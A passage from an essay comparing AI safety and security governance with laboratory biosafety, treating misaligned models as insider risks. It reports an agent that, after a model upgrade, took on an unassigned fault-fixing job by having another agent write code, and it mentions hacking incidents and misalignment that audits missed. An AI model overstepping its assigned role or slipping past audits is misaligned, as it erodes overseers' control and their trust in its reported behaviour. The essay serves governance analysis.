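Unlike a pathogen, which has no aims, a misaligned model may resemble an insider because it can misuse access that people have given it. This blurs the line between accident and intent.

Organizations have been slow to adjust their insider-risk rules to AI models. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that US government definitions of insider risk already include harm done "unwittingly", but that most of the rules apply only to people. At a company with similar rules, the insider program could ignore models while the alignment team ignores break-ins, or two teams could claim the same work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the security field, includes agents that act against the systems they run in, which alignment researchers also study. Biology laboratories can usually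 divide their work by intent without these problems because the bacteria they handle have no intentions.

Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights, so weights are more like a published method for making a virus more contagious than a vial of the virus. Comparisons with freezers and inventories therefore understate how important it is to prevent the first theft.

However, copying also helps investigators. A biosafety officer cannot replay a spill with the same tired worker, but an AI company can run the same model again under slightly different conditions, as Anthropic did after its hacking tests went wrong. In the password case, the company could run the agent a hundred times in a sealed copy of the system, with the suspicious file removed. If the agent still took the password in most runs, planted instructions would be an unlikely explanation. Alignment and security staff could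 settle much of their disagreement with such experiments.

Laboratories also face more outside pressure than AI companies do. A British laboratory's safety officer can appeal to the safety regulator, and its security manager can appeal to the police. AI companies still largely oversee themselves, despite new laws in some places, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues judged in 2024 that voluntary self-regulation had not been enough. An AI company's alignment and security chiefs may be able to appeal only to the chief executive and the board, so separating them would give them less independence than the British regulators have. Laboratory workers also have a personal reason to be careful, because they are often the first to fall ill when something goes wrong, while an AI researcher's mistake usually harms somebody else.

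Finally, AI products change much faster than pathogens in a freezer. Clinton describes an agent that helped Anthropic's staff respond to faults in its software. In November 2025 the company moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or instructions. While waiting for a human to arrive, the agent tried for the first time to get a fault fixed, by having another agent write the code. A person reviewed the change before it went live, so the existing limits worked. But nobody had given the agent that job, and a risk assessment based on what the older model did would have missed this new behavior.

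Clinton concludes that a company can't govern such systems with a list of risks it reviews every three months. The same goes for a list of who is responsible for what, since an agent that only read files last month may now be asking other agents to change them.

Testing before release doesn't solve this. Anthropic acknowledged that its audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as its models showed in the hacking incidents. A security team that relaxed its precautions because a model had passed alignment tests would have been relying on those audits. Laboratories made a similar mistake when they shipped anthrax that had passed a faulty test for live spores. But they could expect the next batch of anthrax to behave like the last one, and AI labs have less reason to expect that of a new model.
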